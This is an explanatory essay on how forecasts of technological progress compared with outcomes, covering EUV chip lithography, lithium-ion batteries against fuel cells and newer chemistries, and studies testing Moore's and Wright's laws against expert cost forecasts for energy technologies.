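VerWey's history shows that EUV faced doubts as well as hype. When researchers at Bell Labs proposed an early version to the American government in 1986, reviewers replied that silicon chips would never need features of 0.1 micrometres. In 1997, a task force from the industry consortium SEMATECH ranked EUV, the eventual successor to optical lithography, fourth among the candidates, behind methods using X-rays, electrons and ions.

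Its supporters were much too optimistic about timing:

| Forecast or target | Outcome |
|---|---|
| In the late 1990s, an Intel-led consortium aimed to have a factory-ready machine by 2004 | It had built only a prototype when it closed in 2004 |
| In the mid-2000s, ASML, Nikon and Canon promised production-ready machines by 2009 | ASML shipped its first production system in 2013, after the other two had withdrawn |
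| In 2005, a conference speaker said nobody would ever print a wafer for profit with EUV | Chipmakers began selling EUV-made chips in 2019 |
| In 2005, Pease saw no prospect of anything displacing optical lithography within ten years | Correct |

The dates in the first two rows were partly commitments to funders and customers, so they may not reflect what the engineers privately expected. Much of the delay came from problems with EUV itself, including weak light sources and mask defects. VerWey adds that the success of optical lithography made EUV less urgent. The quoted price per machine also rose from $15 to $20 million in 2001 to $120 million in 2010. In 2012 ASML, a Dutch company and by then the only developer left, turned to Intel, Samsung and TSMC for billions of dollars in exchange for shares.

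TSMC began volume production with EUV in the second quarter of 2019 (TSMC, 2019), in a version of its 7-nanometre process. The name "7-nanometre" refers to a generation of chips and is not a measurement. The original version, without EUV, had already been in volume production for more than a year. The advantage of EUV at that point was that it required fewer steps. ASML estimates that a 7-nanometre chip takes nine lithography steps with EUV and 34 without it.

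By 2026, the most advanced chips needed EUV, but it had not made the older machines obsolete. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, ASML shipped 48 EUV machines and 131 immersion machines in 2025, and immersion still prints most of the layers in the most advanced chips. The Chinese company SMIC, which can't buy EUV machines because of export controls, has made 7-nanometre chips with immersion and multiple patterning, though it's unclear how many of them work.

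ASML is now improving EUV by a familiar method, raising the numerical aperture. Its High NA machines raise it from 0.33 to 0.55, which makes the smallest feature 40 percent narrower but, by the equation above, cuts the depth of focus by almost two-thirds. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced in July that Intel was using the machines for certain layers of some of its processors. In *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker*, Huang (2026) counted ten machines operating at four customers in September and argued that adoption now depends mainly on cost. Each High NA machine costs about $400 million, twice as much as a standard EUV machine. The Business Times' *ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA* reports that Samsung and SK Hynix plan to use High NA machines in production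 from 2028 and TSMC from 2030.

### Refinement or replacement?

Whether the old forecasts eventually came true depends partly on whether EUV counts as X-ray lithography. Researchers originally called it soft X-ray projection lithography. According to VerWey, they renamed it in 1993, partly to distance it from X-ray lithography, which hadn't worked, and make it sound like an extension of the successful deep ultraviolet lithography. Pease still classed it as a form of X-ray lithography in 2005. By his definition, X-rays did replace ordinary light for the finest layers, about thirty years later than forecast.

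EUV is better described as a replacement in basic design than as a refinement, though it has replaced the older machines for only some layers. Nobody could have turned an immersion machine into an EUV machine by improving its parts, because the light source, optics and masks all had to be new. They took more than thirty years to develop. There are still good reasons to count EUV as a refinement, since it keeps the principle of optical projection. It projects a reduced image of a mask onto resist, and it obeys the same two equations as the machines of the 1970s. It also isn't really what the early forecasters had in mind, because the X-ray machines that IBM backed had no lens and cast a full-size shadow.

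This also limits what the history shows about steady improvement. Refinement kept optical lithography ahead for decades longer than experts expected, but chipmakers eventually decided that a new kind of machine was worth its price. A forecaster who concluded in 2005 that optical lithography would always beat its rivals would have been right for the next ten years and then increasingly wrong.

### Silicon's other challengers

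Silicon itself survived similar challenges. Electrons move several times faster through gallium arsenide than through silicon, and in the 1980s its supporters expected it to replace silicon in the fastest computers. The supercomputer designer Seymour Cray used it for the Cray-3, but his company installed only one before going bankrupt in 1995. Silicon was cheaper and easier to manufacture, and silicon chips kept getting faster. Gallium arsenide found a market in lasers and the radio circuits of mobile phones.

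IBM also spent years on superconducting logic, which uses very fast switches cooled to within a few degrees of absolute zero. It ended its main project in 1983, after trouble with the memory chips and at a time when silicon was expected to close much of the speed gap. Like X-ray lithography, both challengers had manufacturing problems, so improvements in silicon are only part of the explanation.

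### A limit that held

Chipmakers did run into a physical limit on voltage. In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed that shrinking a transistor and lowering its voltage in the same proportion keeps the power used per square millimetre of chip constant, even though the transistors are more densely packed and switch faster. For about thirty years, chipmakers could therefore raise speeds without overheating their chips.

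This stopped working in the mid-2000s. A transistor needs a threshold voltage to switch on, and lowering that threshold lets more current leak through while the transistor is off. In an ideal conventional transistor at room temperature, each 60-millivolt reduction increases the leakage tenfold. That figure comes from the thermal energy of electrons, so better manufacturing can't reduce it. The speed of Intel's fastest desktop processors rose 38-fold between 1994 and 2004, from 100 megahertz to 3.8 gigahertz, but had reached only about 6 gigahertz by 2024.

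Engineers' success in getting past the limits of lithography would have badly misled anyone forecasting clock speeds. The limit of 1.44 micrometres depended on mirrors, working habits and resists, all of which people could improve, while the voltage limit depended mainly on temperature. But even a correct physical limit may apply to only one way of making progress. Chipmakers got around the lower limit on k1 by exposing the wafer more than once. When clock speeds stalled, they put several processors on each chip, which helped mainly with work that could be divided among them.

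## How did lithium-ion batteries fare against the technologies forecast to replace them?

For decades, no rival technology has replaced lithium-ion batteries, much as X-ray lithography did not replace optical lithography. Carmakers promised hydrogen fuel cells in the 1990s, and laboratories later promised lithium-air, lithium-sulfur and solid-state batteries. But fuel cell cars missed their first deadlines before lithium-ion cars could compete with them. Much of the improvement in lithium-ion batteries also came from new materials, which not everyone would call refinement.

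### Cells, tanks and kilowatt-hours

A lithium-ion cell has two electrodes with a liquid electrolyte between them. In a charged cell, lithium sits between the layers of a graphite anode. When the cell powers a motor, lithium ions cross the electrolyte to the cathode, usually a metal oxide, while electrons travel there through the motor. Charging moves the ions and electrons back to the anode.

A hydrogen fuel cell also has an anode and a cathode, but its fuel comes from a tank. A catalyst, usually platinum, splits the hydrogen into protons and electrons. The protons cross a membrane while the electrons go through the motor, and both combine with oxygen from the air on the other side to form water.

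To double a car's range, a battery maker needs twice as many cells, while a fuel cell maker needs only a bigger tank. This made fuel cells look like the natural choice for long distances.

Battery buyers care about cost per kilowatt-hour (kWh), energy density and cycle life. One kWh moves a typical electric car about six kilometres. Energy density is the energy stored per litre or kilogram, and cycle life is the number of times a battery can be charged before it loses a set share of its capacity, often 20 percent. A new battery has to do reasonably well on all three at once, but its developers can choose to publicise only the most impressive figure.

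### The fuel cell cars of 2004

In December 1997, Ford agreed to join Daimler-Benz and the Canadian company Ballard in developing fuel cells. Their announcement, carried by The Auto Channel (1997), aimed for engines that could support commercial sales by 2004. It said fuel cells should cost less than batteries, without their limited range or the expense of replacing worn-out packs. The forecasts became more specific over the next few years:

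| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 1998: Ballard and its partners aim to mass-produce 100,000 zero-emission vehicles by 2004–2005 | In late 2003, DaimlerChrysler expected to have more than 100 on the road by the end of 2004 |
| 2000: DaimlerChrysler promises city buses in 2002 and passenger cars two years later | Buses entered service in 2003, and customers received test cars in 2004 |
| Early 2000s: General Motors aims for a commercially viable car by 2010, and to be the first company to sell a million | It put about 100 test cars on the road from 2007 |
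| 2003: The US government aims to make fuel cell cars practical for large numbers of Americans by 2020 | Americans had bought or leased fewer than 10,000 by the end of 2020 |

The target of 100,000 comes from a Ballard presentation reported by The Auto Channel (1998), and the launch dates come from CSRwire's *Market launch of First Fuel Cell Vehicles from DaimlerChrysler in Two Years* (2000). By 2003, DaimlerChrysler was counting vans and buses as well as cars to reach 100 vehicles (The Auto Channel, *DaimlerChrysler to Expand On-Road Fleet of Fuel Cell Vehicles*). DW's *Schröder's Lean, Green Machine* describes a test fleet of 60 cars with a range of 160 kilometres, so the cars did not yet have even the range advantage that had been promised.

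In 2004, Ford unveiled what AltEnergyMag's *Ballard Powers First Ford Production Fuel Cell-Powered Focus* (2004) called its first "production" fuel cell vehicles, but they were for a US government demonstration programme. Stellantis' *A Driving Force to the Future* (2004) likewise describes DaimlerChrysler's first deliveries as part of a fleet test. Someone reading only the launch announcements might have mistakenly thought that the forecast dates had been met.

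Toyota began selling a fuel cell car, the Mirai, in Japan in December 2014. By the end of 2022, the International Energy Agency (IEA) counted about 72,000 fuel cell vehicles of all kinds worldwide, still fewer than the number Ballard and its partners had planned for 2005. Buyers bought more than 10 million plug-in electric cars in 2022 alone.

### Why fuel cells lost the car market

Competition from lithium-ion batteries can't explain the fuel cell's failure in 2004. The few electric cars on American roads around 2000 mostly used lead-acid or nickel-metal hydride batteries, and carmakers were withdrawing them. Fuel cells missed their first target dates because they were too expensive and not durable enough, and because drivers had nowhere to buy hydrogen. Their developers had overrated them, and had in any case hoped to replace the petrol engine, not the lithium-ion battery.

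Daimler-Benz recognised early that hydrogen supply would be a problem. In 1997 Ferdinand Panik, the head of its fuel cell project, said hydrogen suited fleets that refuelled at a central depot (The Auto Channel, 1997). For private cars he preferred methanol, a liquid fuel that equipment on board would convert to hydrogen. That would have avoided the need for hydrogen filling stations, but every car would have needed a small chemical plant, and the test cars of 2004 carried hydrogen tanks instead. Companies were then reluctant to build stations for so few cars, and few people wanted a car they couldn't refuel. Battery cars had less of a problem because many owners could charge them at home.

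Government support may have helped batteries win, but hydrogen had government support too. President Bush announced $1.2 billion for hydrogen research in 2003, and California's rules for years gave carmakers more credit for a fuel cell car than for most battery cars. In 2009, the Obama administration tried to cut funding for research on hydrogen cars, but Congress restored it. China later subsidised battery cars on a much larger scale, which helped its manufacturers expand.

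Better batteries mattered most after 2010, when fuel cells might have had a second chance. Toyota's Mirai could travel about 500 kilometres and refuel in minutes, but battery cars were approaching that range and already had far more places to charge. They also use electricity more efficiently, since turning it into hydrogen and back wastes more than half of it. In *New Record Lows for Battery Prices*, McKerracher, an analyst at BloombergNEF, jokes that Toyota can be relied on every year to insist that fuel cell cars are just around the corner. Breakthrough bias in the strict sense explains that persistence better than it explains the forecasts of 1998.

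### The 500-mile battery

IBM began its Battery 500 project in 2009 to develop a battery that could take a family car 500 miles, or 800 kilometres. It chose lithium-air, in which lithium reacts with oxygen from outside the cell. Such a battery doesn't need a heavy metal oxide cathode, so in theory it can store far more energy per kilogram. In Scientific American's *Second Wind*, the project's leader, Winfried Wilcke, said he was aiming for 1,000 watt-hours per kilogram, several times what lithium-ion cells could store.

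IBM warned that lithium-air batteries wouldn't be on sale until at least 2020 and possibly not until 2030, according to Talking Points Memo's *IBM Races Energy Dept. for Electric Car Battery Bragging Rights*. HuffPost's *EV's Holy Grail* reports that Wilcke compared the project to climbing Everest and said there was no guarantee of reaching the summit. In the laboratory, reactive forms of oxygen attacked the electrolyte and the electrode, so cells tended to wear out after relatively few charges. No carmaker sells a lithium-air car, though IBM had not promised one by now.

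The project was less careful in its forecast for lithium-ion. *The Battery 500 Project*, a text reposted by the blog everlighttstory that appears to be IBM's own, put the range of electric cars at about 100 miles. It said lithium-ion "stands little chance" of being both light enough for a 500-mile range and cheap enough for a typical family car. In 2021 a lithium-ion car, the Lucid Air, achieved an official American range of 520 miles, but that version cost $169,000.

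Falling prices have brought lithium-ion batteries much closer to passing the second test. If a car uses 0.175 kWh per kilometre, it needs a 140 kWh battery to travel 800 kilometres. That battery would have cost about $206,000 at the 2010 average price of $1,474 per kWh that McKerracher gives, and would cost about $16,400 at the 2026 average of $117. That is still a lot for a family car, so IBM's statement may still be narrowly true, but anyone who gave up on lithium-ion because of it would have made a serious mistake.

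IBM's researchers also misjudged what drivers needed. They wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *An Electric Car Battery That Will Get You From Paris to Brussels* that electric cars would remain mostly niche products until they had an affordable 800-kilometre battery. About one in four cars sold worldwide in 2025 was electric, according to IEA figures in Wissen Research's *Global Lithium-Ion Battery Market Set for Strong Growth* (2026), and most had a much shorter range. The IEA's count includes plug-in hybrids, which can run on petrol when the battery is empty, so the researchers weren't entirely wrong about range.

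### Promises of sulfur and solid electrolytes

Lithium-sulfur batteries use a cathode of sulfur, which is light and very cheap. Sulfur compounds tend to dissolve in the electrolyte and drift to the other electrode, which shortens the battery's life. Oxis Energy, a British company, said in January 2020 that it was close to 500 watt-hours per kilogram, but it went into administration in May 2021. Lyten, an American company, announced in 2024 that it would build a lithium-sulfur factory in Nevada and open it in 2027.

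A solid-state battery uses a solid electrolyte instead of a liquid one. This may make it safe to use an anode of pure lithium metal, which would let the battery store more energy. Toyota said in 2017 that it would commercialise solid-state batteries in the early 2020s, and later moved the date to 2027 or 2028. In 2018, Volkswagen and the American company QuantumScape aimed to have a production line by 2025. In September 2025, QuantumScape's cells powered a demonstration motorcycle.

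These targets came from companies that had investors to impress. The companies were also ones that made news, so we can't use their targets to estimate how often battery forecasts fail in general. Lithium-ion was itself once the challenger. Sony first sold lithium-ion cells in 1991, and they later replaced nickel batteries in phones and laptops.

### How fast lithium-ion improved

Ziegler and Trancik (2020), in *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, combined 25 series of cell prices and found that the inflation-adjusted price per kWh had fallen by about 97 percent since 1991. The decline averaged 13 percent a year between 1992 and 2016. Cells also became more compact, and counting energy density as part of what a battery provides raises the average decline to 17 percent a year.

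Forecasters who looked up the rate before then would have found very different answers. Price data used in earlier studies implied yearly declines of anywhere from 8.8 to 29 percent. A battery costing $100 today would cost $40 in ten years at the slower rate and $3 at the faster one. Anyone comparing a future fuel cell or lithium-air battery with a future lithium-ion battery needed to know the rate.

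More recent figures come from BloombergNEF's yearly survey of prices for battery packs, which include the casing and electronics as well as the cells. The 2026 average of $117 per kWh was 92 percent below the 2010 level after inflation, according to EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026). That is an average fall of nearly 15 percent a year.

However, the 2026 price was 5 percent higher than the year before, only the second rise since the survey began. In *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*, Kothari (2026) attributes the rise largely to demand for batteries that store power for the grid, and to tariffs and taxes. Pack prices rose by 23 percent for grid storage but by only 2 percent for battery-electric cars.

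Bloomberg's *Why global battery prices are expected to drop again in 2026* (2025) reported that BloombergNEF expected the price to fall to $105 in 2026. The new survey restates the 2025 price as $111 instead of $108, probably to allow for inflation. On the forecast's basis, the 2026 price was about $114, so the forecast was roughly 8 percent too low, a small case of trusting steady improvement too much.

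The rise in price doesn't mean the technology got worse, and engineering explains only part of the record low in 2025. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) attributes that year's fall partly to overcapacity and "cut-throat competition" among Chinese manufacturers. Measuring how much came from better batteries requires breaking the cost into its components.

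### Where the savings came from

*Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline* (Ziegler, Song and Trancik, 2021) estimates that one standard type of cylindrical cell cost $810 per kWh to manufacture in the late 1990s and $210 in the early 2010s. The researchers wrote an equation for this cost, with terms such as the price of the cathode material, the thickness of the foils and the size of the factory, and used it to work out how much of the $600 per kWh saving came from the change in each term.

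When several terms change at once, the method divides the saving among them according to their proportional changes. Suppose a cell costs $4 to make and stores 5 watt-hours, and a later one costs $2 and stores 10. The cost per watt-hour has fallen from 80 cents to 20. Either change alone would have halved it, so the method attributes 30 of the 60 cents saved to each.

Fitting more charge into the same size of cell made the largest contribution, 38 percent, and cheaper cathode materials contributed 18 percent. Based on the study's figures for charge and voltage, the energy stored in a cell the size of a man's thumb rose from about 5.3 watt-hours to 10.9.

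Ziegler and colleagues then assigned each change to a broader cause:

| Cause | Share of the decline | Saving per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 54% | $324 |
| Economies of scale | 30% | $180 |
| Learning by doing | 2% | $12 |
| Other | 14% | $84 |

Research here means any work that needed a laboratory or a pilot production line, whether a government or a company paid for it. Learning by doing means improvements that came from running a full-scale factory. Over 90 percent of the research share, or about half of the whole decline, came from chemistry and materials science. Ziegler told MIT News that research was still the biggest contributor after batteries went on sale, when some analysts expected it to matter less.

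Some of these assignments are guesses, as the study acknowledges. For example, it divides the fall in the price of cathode material equally between research, scale and other causes, because metal prices, better recipes and larger plants all played a part. Under extreme alternative assignments, research was still nearly always the largest contributor. Learning by doing could account for more than 2 percent of the decline, though. The falling cost of running a factory of a given size accounts for 6.3 percent, and the study counts all of that as "other" for lack of data.

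The share of the decline credited to chemistry is more debatable. The cathode's capacity to hold charge rose by 81 percent. The study found that each gram of cathode material held about 30 percent more charge, and that manufacturers packed in 40 percent more material, partly by using thinner foils. More than half of the rise therefore came from packing. Yet the study credits 90 percent of the rise to chemistry and materials science, which it defines to include processing. If only the better material counted as chemistry, chemistry's share of the total decline would drop from about half to about 40 percent.

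### Is a new cathode an incremental improvement?

This breakdown counts against the idea that refinement happens mainly on the factory floor. Learning by doing contributed very little to the improvement in batteries, even allowing for the costs under "other", whereas Tremblay's paper mills gained a lot from small changes that nobody recorded. Much of the improvement in batteries came from the laboratory, as people who believe in breakthroughs would have expected.

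By the definition used for refrigerators, however, most of these changes were still incremental. Lithium ions still move between two electrodes through a liquid, as they did in 1991. Researchers replaced some of the cobalt in the cathode with nickel, manganese or aluminium, which changed the material but not the working principle. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could often use such materials in existing cell designs and factories, and that this may help explain the rapid progress. Lithium-air lacked this advantage because it needed a new kind of cell.

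Lithium iron phosphate (LFP) is a harder case. It has a different crystal structure from the oxides and contains no cobalt or nickel. Researchers in Texas reported it as a cathode in 1997. It stores less energy per kilogram than nickel-based cathodes, which many carmakers outside China preferred. LFP came back around 2020, when manufacturers learned to fit more cells into each pack by leaving out much of the internal casing. According to Wissen Research, it made up over 55 percent of electric vehicle battery deployment in 2025. BloombergNEF put the average LFP pack that year at $81 per kWh, compared with $128 for packs with nickel, manganese and cobalt.

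A chemist could reasonably call the return of lithium iron phosphate (LFP) a replacement. A 2010 forecast that a different chemistry would take over electric cars would have been right if it meant LFP but wrong if it meant lithium-air, though both use lithium. Ziegler and colleagues left LFP prices out of their estimate for the early 2010s to compare like with like, so their breakdown of the cost decline doesn't show how much LFP's return has saved.

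The label matters less for a forecast than the mistake it can lead to. A forecaster who expected lithium-ion to improve only through larger and better-run factories would have missed about half of the decline in cost. Lithium-ion could also use promising new materials, so it would have been a mistake to conclude from their appearance that lithium-ion was finished.

### Sodium-ion and solid-state cells in late 2026

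Sodium-ion cells work like lithium-ion cells but use sodium, which is far more abundant than lithium. They usually store less energy per kilogram but perform better in the cold. Small Chinese cars with sodium-ion batteries reached customers in early 2024, and a grid storage plant in Hubei began using the batteries that year. CATL, the largest battery maker, announced a new sodium-ion range in 2025.

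Sodium-ion cells still cost more than LFP cells. BloombergNEF's 2026 survey included a sodium-ion price for the first time, which Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026) gives as $80 per kWh in China, compared with $58 for an LFP cell. Sodium-ion looked more attractive in 2022, when lithium was extremely expensive, but its price then collapsed. If LFP cells now fall 5 percent a year in price, sodium-ion cells would have to fall about 11 percent a year to catch up by 2031. That is possible for a product so early in its life, especially if lithium becomes scarce again.

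Solid-state cells are further behind. Some Chinese cars use "semi-solid" batteries, which contain some liquid, and Nio began offering one in 2024. Carmakers have tested fully solid cells on the road, but Wissen Research still described solid-state batteries as in development in November 2026. Toyota has until 2028 to meet its current target for them.

If solid-state cells succeed, people may disagree about whether the forecasts of a breakthrough were right, because most designs still move lithium ions between two electrodes. Toyota could claim the cells as its breakthrough. BloombergNEF could count them towards another fall in the price of lithium-ion batteries, since it lists solid electrolytes among the improvements it expects to make lithium-ion packs cheaper.

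## Do forecasters underestimate steady improvement across many technologies?

Batteries and chip printing both improved further than many experts expected, but two examples don't show that forecasters usually underestimate improvement. Broader comparisons of forecasts with outcomes exist mainly for energy, where forecasters have usually underestimated how far costs would fall. For solar power, they underestimated it by a wide margin. The main exception is nuclear power, which forecasters expected to get cheaper but which became more expensive.

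### Two rules for falling costs

A performance curve plots a technology's cost or performance against time or cumulative production. Forecasters usually extend the curve using one of two rules.

Under the general form of Moore's law, a product's cost falls by the same percentage every year. Gordon Moore's original observation was about the number of transistors on a chip, but the rule can describe the cost of any product. If the cost falls by 10 percent a year, then after t years it is 0.9^t times the original cost.

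Under Wright's law, a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage, called the learning rate, each time cumulative output (the total number ever made) doubles. Theodore Wright proposed the law in 1936 after studying the cost of building aircraft. At a learning rate of 20 percent, ten doublings reduce cost to about 11 percent of the original (0.8^10). Ten doublings multiply cumulative output by about a thousand, so a young product can achieve them in a couple of decades, but a mature one may never do so.

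Wright's law and Moore's law give the same forecast if output grows steadily. Suppose cumulative output doubles every three years and the learning rate is 20 percent. Cost then falls about 7.2 percent a year (0.8^(1/3) ≈ 0.928), and someone fitting Moore's law to past costs would find the same rate. The forecasts differ only when growth changes. If output starts doubling every two years, Wright's law implies a fall of 10.6 percent a year, while Moore's law still implies 7.2 percent.

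Using Wright's law also requires deciding what counts as the same technology. Suppose each doubling of total output cuts cost by 20 percent, and manufacturers have made 1,000 machines of an old type and one of a new type. They then make 1,000 more of the new type. If the new type has its own learning curve, its output has doubled about ten times and its cost has fallen to 11 percent of what it was. If both types share a curve, total output has only doubled and the cost has fallen to 80 percent. *The structure of technological learning* finds the same problem in forecasts for electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water. Different but defensible assumptions about shared learning gave substantially different costs, even with the same learning rate.

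The learning rate is hard to estimate. *How Are Future Energy Technology Costs Estimated?* (Gambhir, Green and colleagues, 2021) reproduces published estimates for solar panels that range from 10 to 47 percent, with a mean of 23 percent. After ten doublings, the cost would fall to 35 percent of the original at the lowest rate, 7 percent at the mean and 0.2 percent at the highest.

### Testing the rules on past data

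Hindcasting is a way to test a forecasting rule without waiting for the future. The researcher picks a past year, fits the rule using only earlier data, forecasts later costs, and compares the forecasts with the actual costs.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six forecasting rules on 62 technologies, with records of 10 to 39 years. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. The two rules were hard to tell apart because output had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. A more elaborate rule that combined time and cumulative output fitted the past well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

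Errors grew with the length of the forecast. The error curve that Nagy and colleagues fitted implies that a typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and nearly 3 after twenty. Using data up to 2009, they expected household solar electricity to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a wider range of 0.4 to 11.

J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond used a version of Moore's law in which each year's cost changes by a constant percentage plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so a bad year permanently raises the path of future costs. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, they started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. These improved at very different rates:

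| Technology | Average fall in cost per year | Cost remaining after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 0.02% |
| Transistors | 39% | 0.7% |
| Solar panels | 10% | 37% |
| Beer (Japan) | 3% | 74% |
| Milk (US) | 2% | 82% |

Their formula for the average squared error, measured against the technology's usual yearly fluctuation, is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first τ comes from future shocks. The τ² term comes from misjudging the trend, a mistake that grows every year the forecaster extends it. Farmer and Lafond mostly used m = 5, which makes the expression in the second bracket 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 30 for ten years ahead. The squared error is therefore 25 times as large, and the typical error 5 times as large. Costs also tend to have runs of good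 or bad years, so Farmer and Lafond added a correction that widens the ranges. The actual errors fitted this pattern well.

A forecaster can't do much better by averaging the predictions of Moore's law and Wright's law. Lafond and colleagues found in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) that when Moore's law predicts too high a cost, Wright's law usually does too.

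These studies tested formulas rather than forecasters, so they don't show what people expect. But they provide a benchmark for judging forecasters. If extending the past trend gives a reasonable forecast, someone who repeatedly predicts less improvement than the trend, and turns out to be wrong, has underrated steady improvement.

### Experts compared with formulas

Jing Meng and colleagues made that comparison in their 2021 paper, *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They studied six energy technologies that had both expert forecasts and observed costs. The expert forecasts came from elicitations, which are formal surveys that ask specialists for a best guess and a range of future costs. Meng and colleagues also used four versions of Moore's and Wright's laws to make forecasts from various past years, then compared both sets of forecasts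 with costs in 2019.

The formulas' middle forecasts were closer than the experts' to the observed cost for five of the six technologies, and their ranges, which were generally wider, contained that cost much more often. But the formulas also tended to err in the same direction as the experts. Middle forecasts were too high for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account by the Italian research centre CMCC that includes interviews with the authors.

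Five out of six is weak evidence of bias, because five or more would be too high about 11 percent of the time even if errors were equally likely in either direction. The technologies also weren't independent, because many governments were supporting clean energy at once. Meng and colleagues think these policies, along with social and market forces, probably explain why costs fell faster than either method predicted. The longest forecasts covered only ten years, and the researchers warn against concluding that formulas will beat experts in general.

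Breakthrough bias can't explain why the formulas underestimated progress, because they only extend past trends. If experts made the same error because nobody foresaw the policies, bias doesn't explain that part of their error either. Only the amount by which experts underestimated progress more than the formulas did could be evidence of bias.

Some of that additional error comes from overconfidence. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that actual costs fall outside experts' ranges too often. Overconfidence may lead to errors in either direction, but Ajay Gambhir, who studies these forecasts at Imperial College London, gave Quartz a reason experts might underestimate cost declines. He said they "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict that a cost will fall by 80 percent in ten years. If he is right, some experts may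 privately expect more improvement than they are willing to forecast.

The questions experts are asked may also affect their forecasts. Gambhir and colleagues note that in most elicitations, experts estimate how costs will depend on research funding, while most learning curves relate costs to how much of the technology people install. An expert who is asked only about research budgets could easily overlook the savings from larger factories. Some researchers defend elicitation because past trends may not predict unique breakthroughs. That is a good reason to consult experts about a technology with no record, but elicitation didn't produce better forecasts for the six established technologies.

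Experts can be more useful when they aren't asked to forecast costs directly. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. They asked experts how complex a technology's components were and how much each installation needed to be customised, then matched the answers to learning rates of similar technologies. They tested the method against the history of solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, and the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 percent. But the researchers already knew how the costs of those three technologies had changed, so a forecast made in advance would be a stronger test.

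### The record on solar power

Solar power is the clearest example of a technology that forecasters underestimated. Farmer and Lafond report that the price of solar panels fell from $256 per watt in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) to $0.82 in 2013. From 1980 to 2013, it fell by about 10 percent a year on average.

Climate researchers rely on integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy, the energy system and the climate together. Way et al. (2022) argued that modelers should update them to reflect the high probability of cheap renewables. According to the summary in Altiorem's *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, solar costs fell by about 15 percent a year between 2010 and 2020, compared with the 2.6 percent a year projected by these models.

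If a solar installation cost $100 in 2010, it would cost $77 in 2020 at the 2.6 percent annual decline the modellers expected, and $20 at the actual rate of 15 percent. Extending the 10 percent trend would have given a forecast of $35. The comparison is rough, because the trend covers only panels and includes data up to 2013, but it suggests that most of the modellers' error came from expecting progress to slow down, and the rest from not expecting it to speed up.

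Modellers had some reason for caution in 2010. Solar panel prices had recently risen because of the cost of materials, and some analysts may have mistaken this interruption for a limit on how far prices could fall. Many models also assumed a minimum cost for the technology. Actual costs repeatedly fell below these minimums, much as optical chip printing passed its supposed limits.

Wind energy costs fell much further after 2015 than specialists surveyed that year had predicted. A later survey, *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, attributes its lower forecasts partly to the cost reductions of the previous five years. The experts had evidently adjusted to the faster decline, but it won't be clear until 2050 whether they adjusted by the right amount.

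Recent work suggests that forecasters still underestimate improvement in solar power, but not in every renewable technology. *Clean technology cost projections*, which compiles data for energy modellers, reports that many projections remain too pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) studies adoption rather than cost. New technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, and then level off, forming an S-shaped curve. Wagenvoort found that the standard ways of fitting this curve place its ceiling too low, sometimes even after 30 percent of the growth has happened.

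Wagenvoort then used 120 historical cases to build a better forecasting method. Its middle forecast for solar energy is about 80,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2050, more than in nearly all the scenarios in the latest completed assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. For wind, it is about 5,000 terawatt-hours, less than in many of those scenarios. The solar forecast is very uncertain, with a 90 percent range of 13,000 to 470,000 terawatt-hours. But if the method is right, the scenarios tend to be too low for solar and too high for wind, and a general tendency to underestimate renewables can't explain both errors.

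Much of this evidence comes from one group of collaborators. Farmer co-wrote both main hindcasting studies and the 2022 paper by Way and colleagues, Way worked on Meng's comparison, and Farmer and Lafond supervised Wagenvoort's thesis. They publish their data and methods, so others can check the results, but agreement between their papers is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

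Solar power is also hard to use as evidence for breakthrough bias because ordinary silicon panels were the incumbent relative to thin-film panels but the challenger relative to coal. An energy modeller who underestimated how much silicon panels would improve made coal look less threatened by competition than it was, which is closer to incumbent bias.

### A hundred innovations from 1967

A broader sample comes from Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, who in 1967 listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright reviewed the list in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us about the Future?* (2002) and found that fewer than half had arrived on time. In computing and communications, about 80 percent had, including home computers and pocket telephones. Failures in other fields included artificial moons to light large areas at night.

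Albright's explanation was that forecasters could see lasting trends in the components behind computing and communications, which kept getting cheaper and more capable. This is plausible, since Moore had published his observation about chips two years before Kahn and Wiener's list. However, a visible trend does not always last. Airliners had also become much faster by 1967, but they cruise no faster today, so anyone who extended that trend would have been badly wrong.

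The speed of the trend may matter more than its visibility. Suppose a forecast says that an innovation will become practical within 33 years, and that this requires a component to become a thousand times cheaper. If the component's cost falls by 39 percent a year, as the cost of transistors did, this takes about 14 years. If progress is a third slower, it takes 21 years, and the forecast is still right. Now suppose the innovation instead needs a material to become half as expensive, and the material's cost falls by 3 percent a year. That takes about 23 years, but if progress is a third slower, it takes about 34, and the forecast is wrong.

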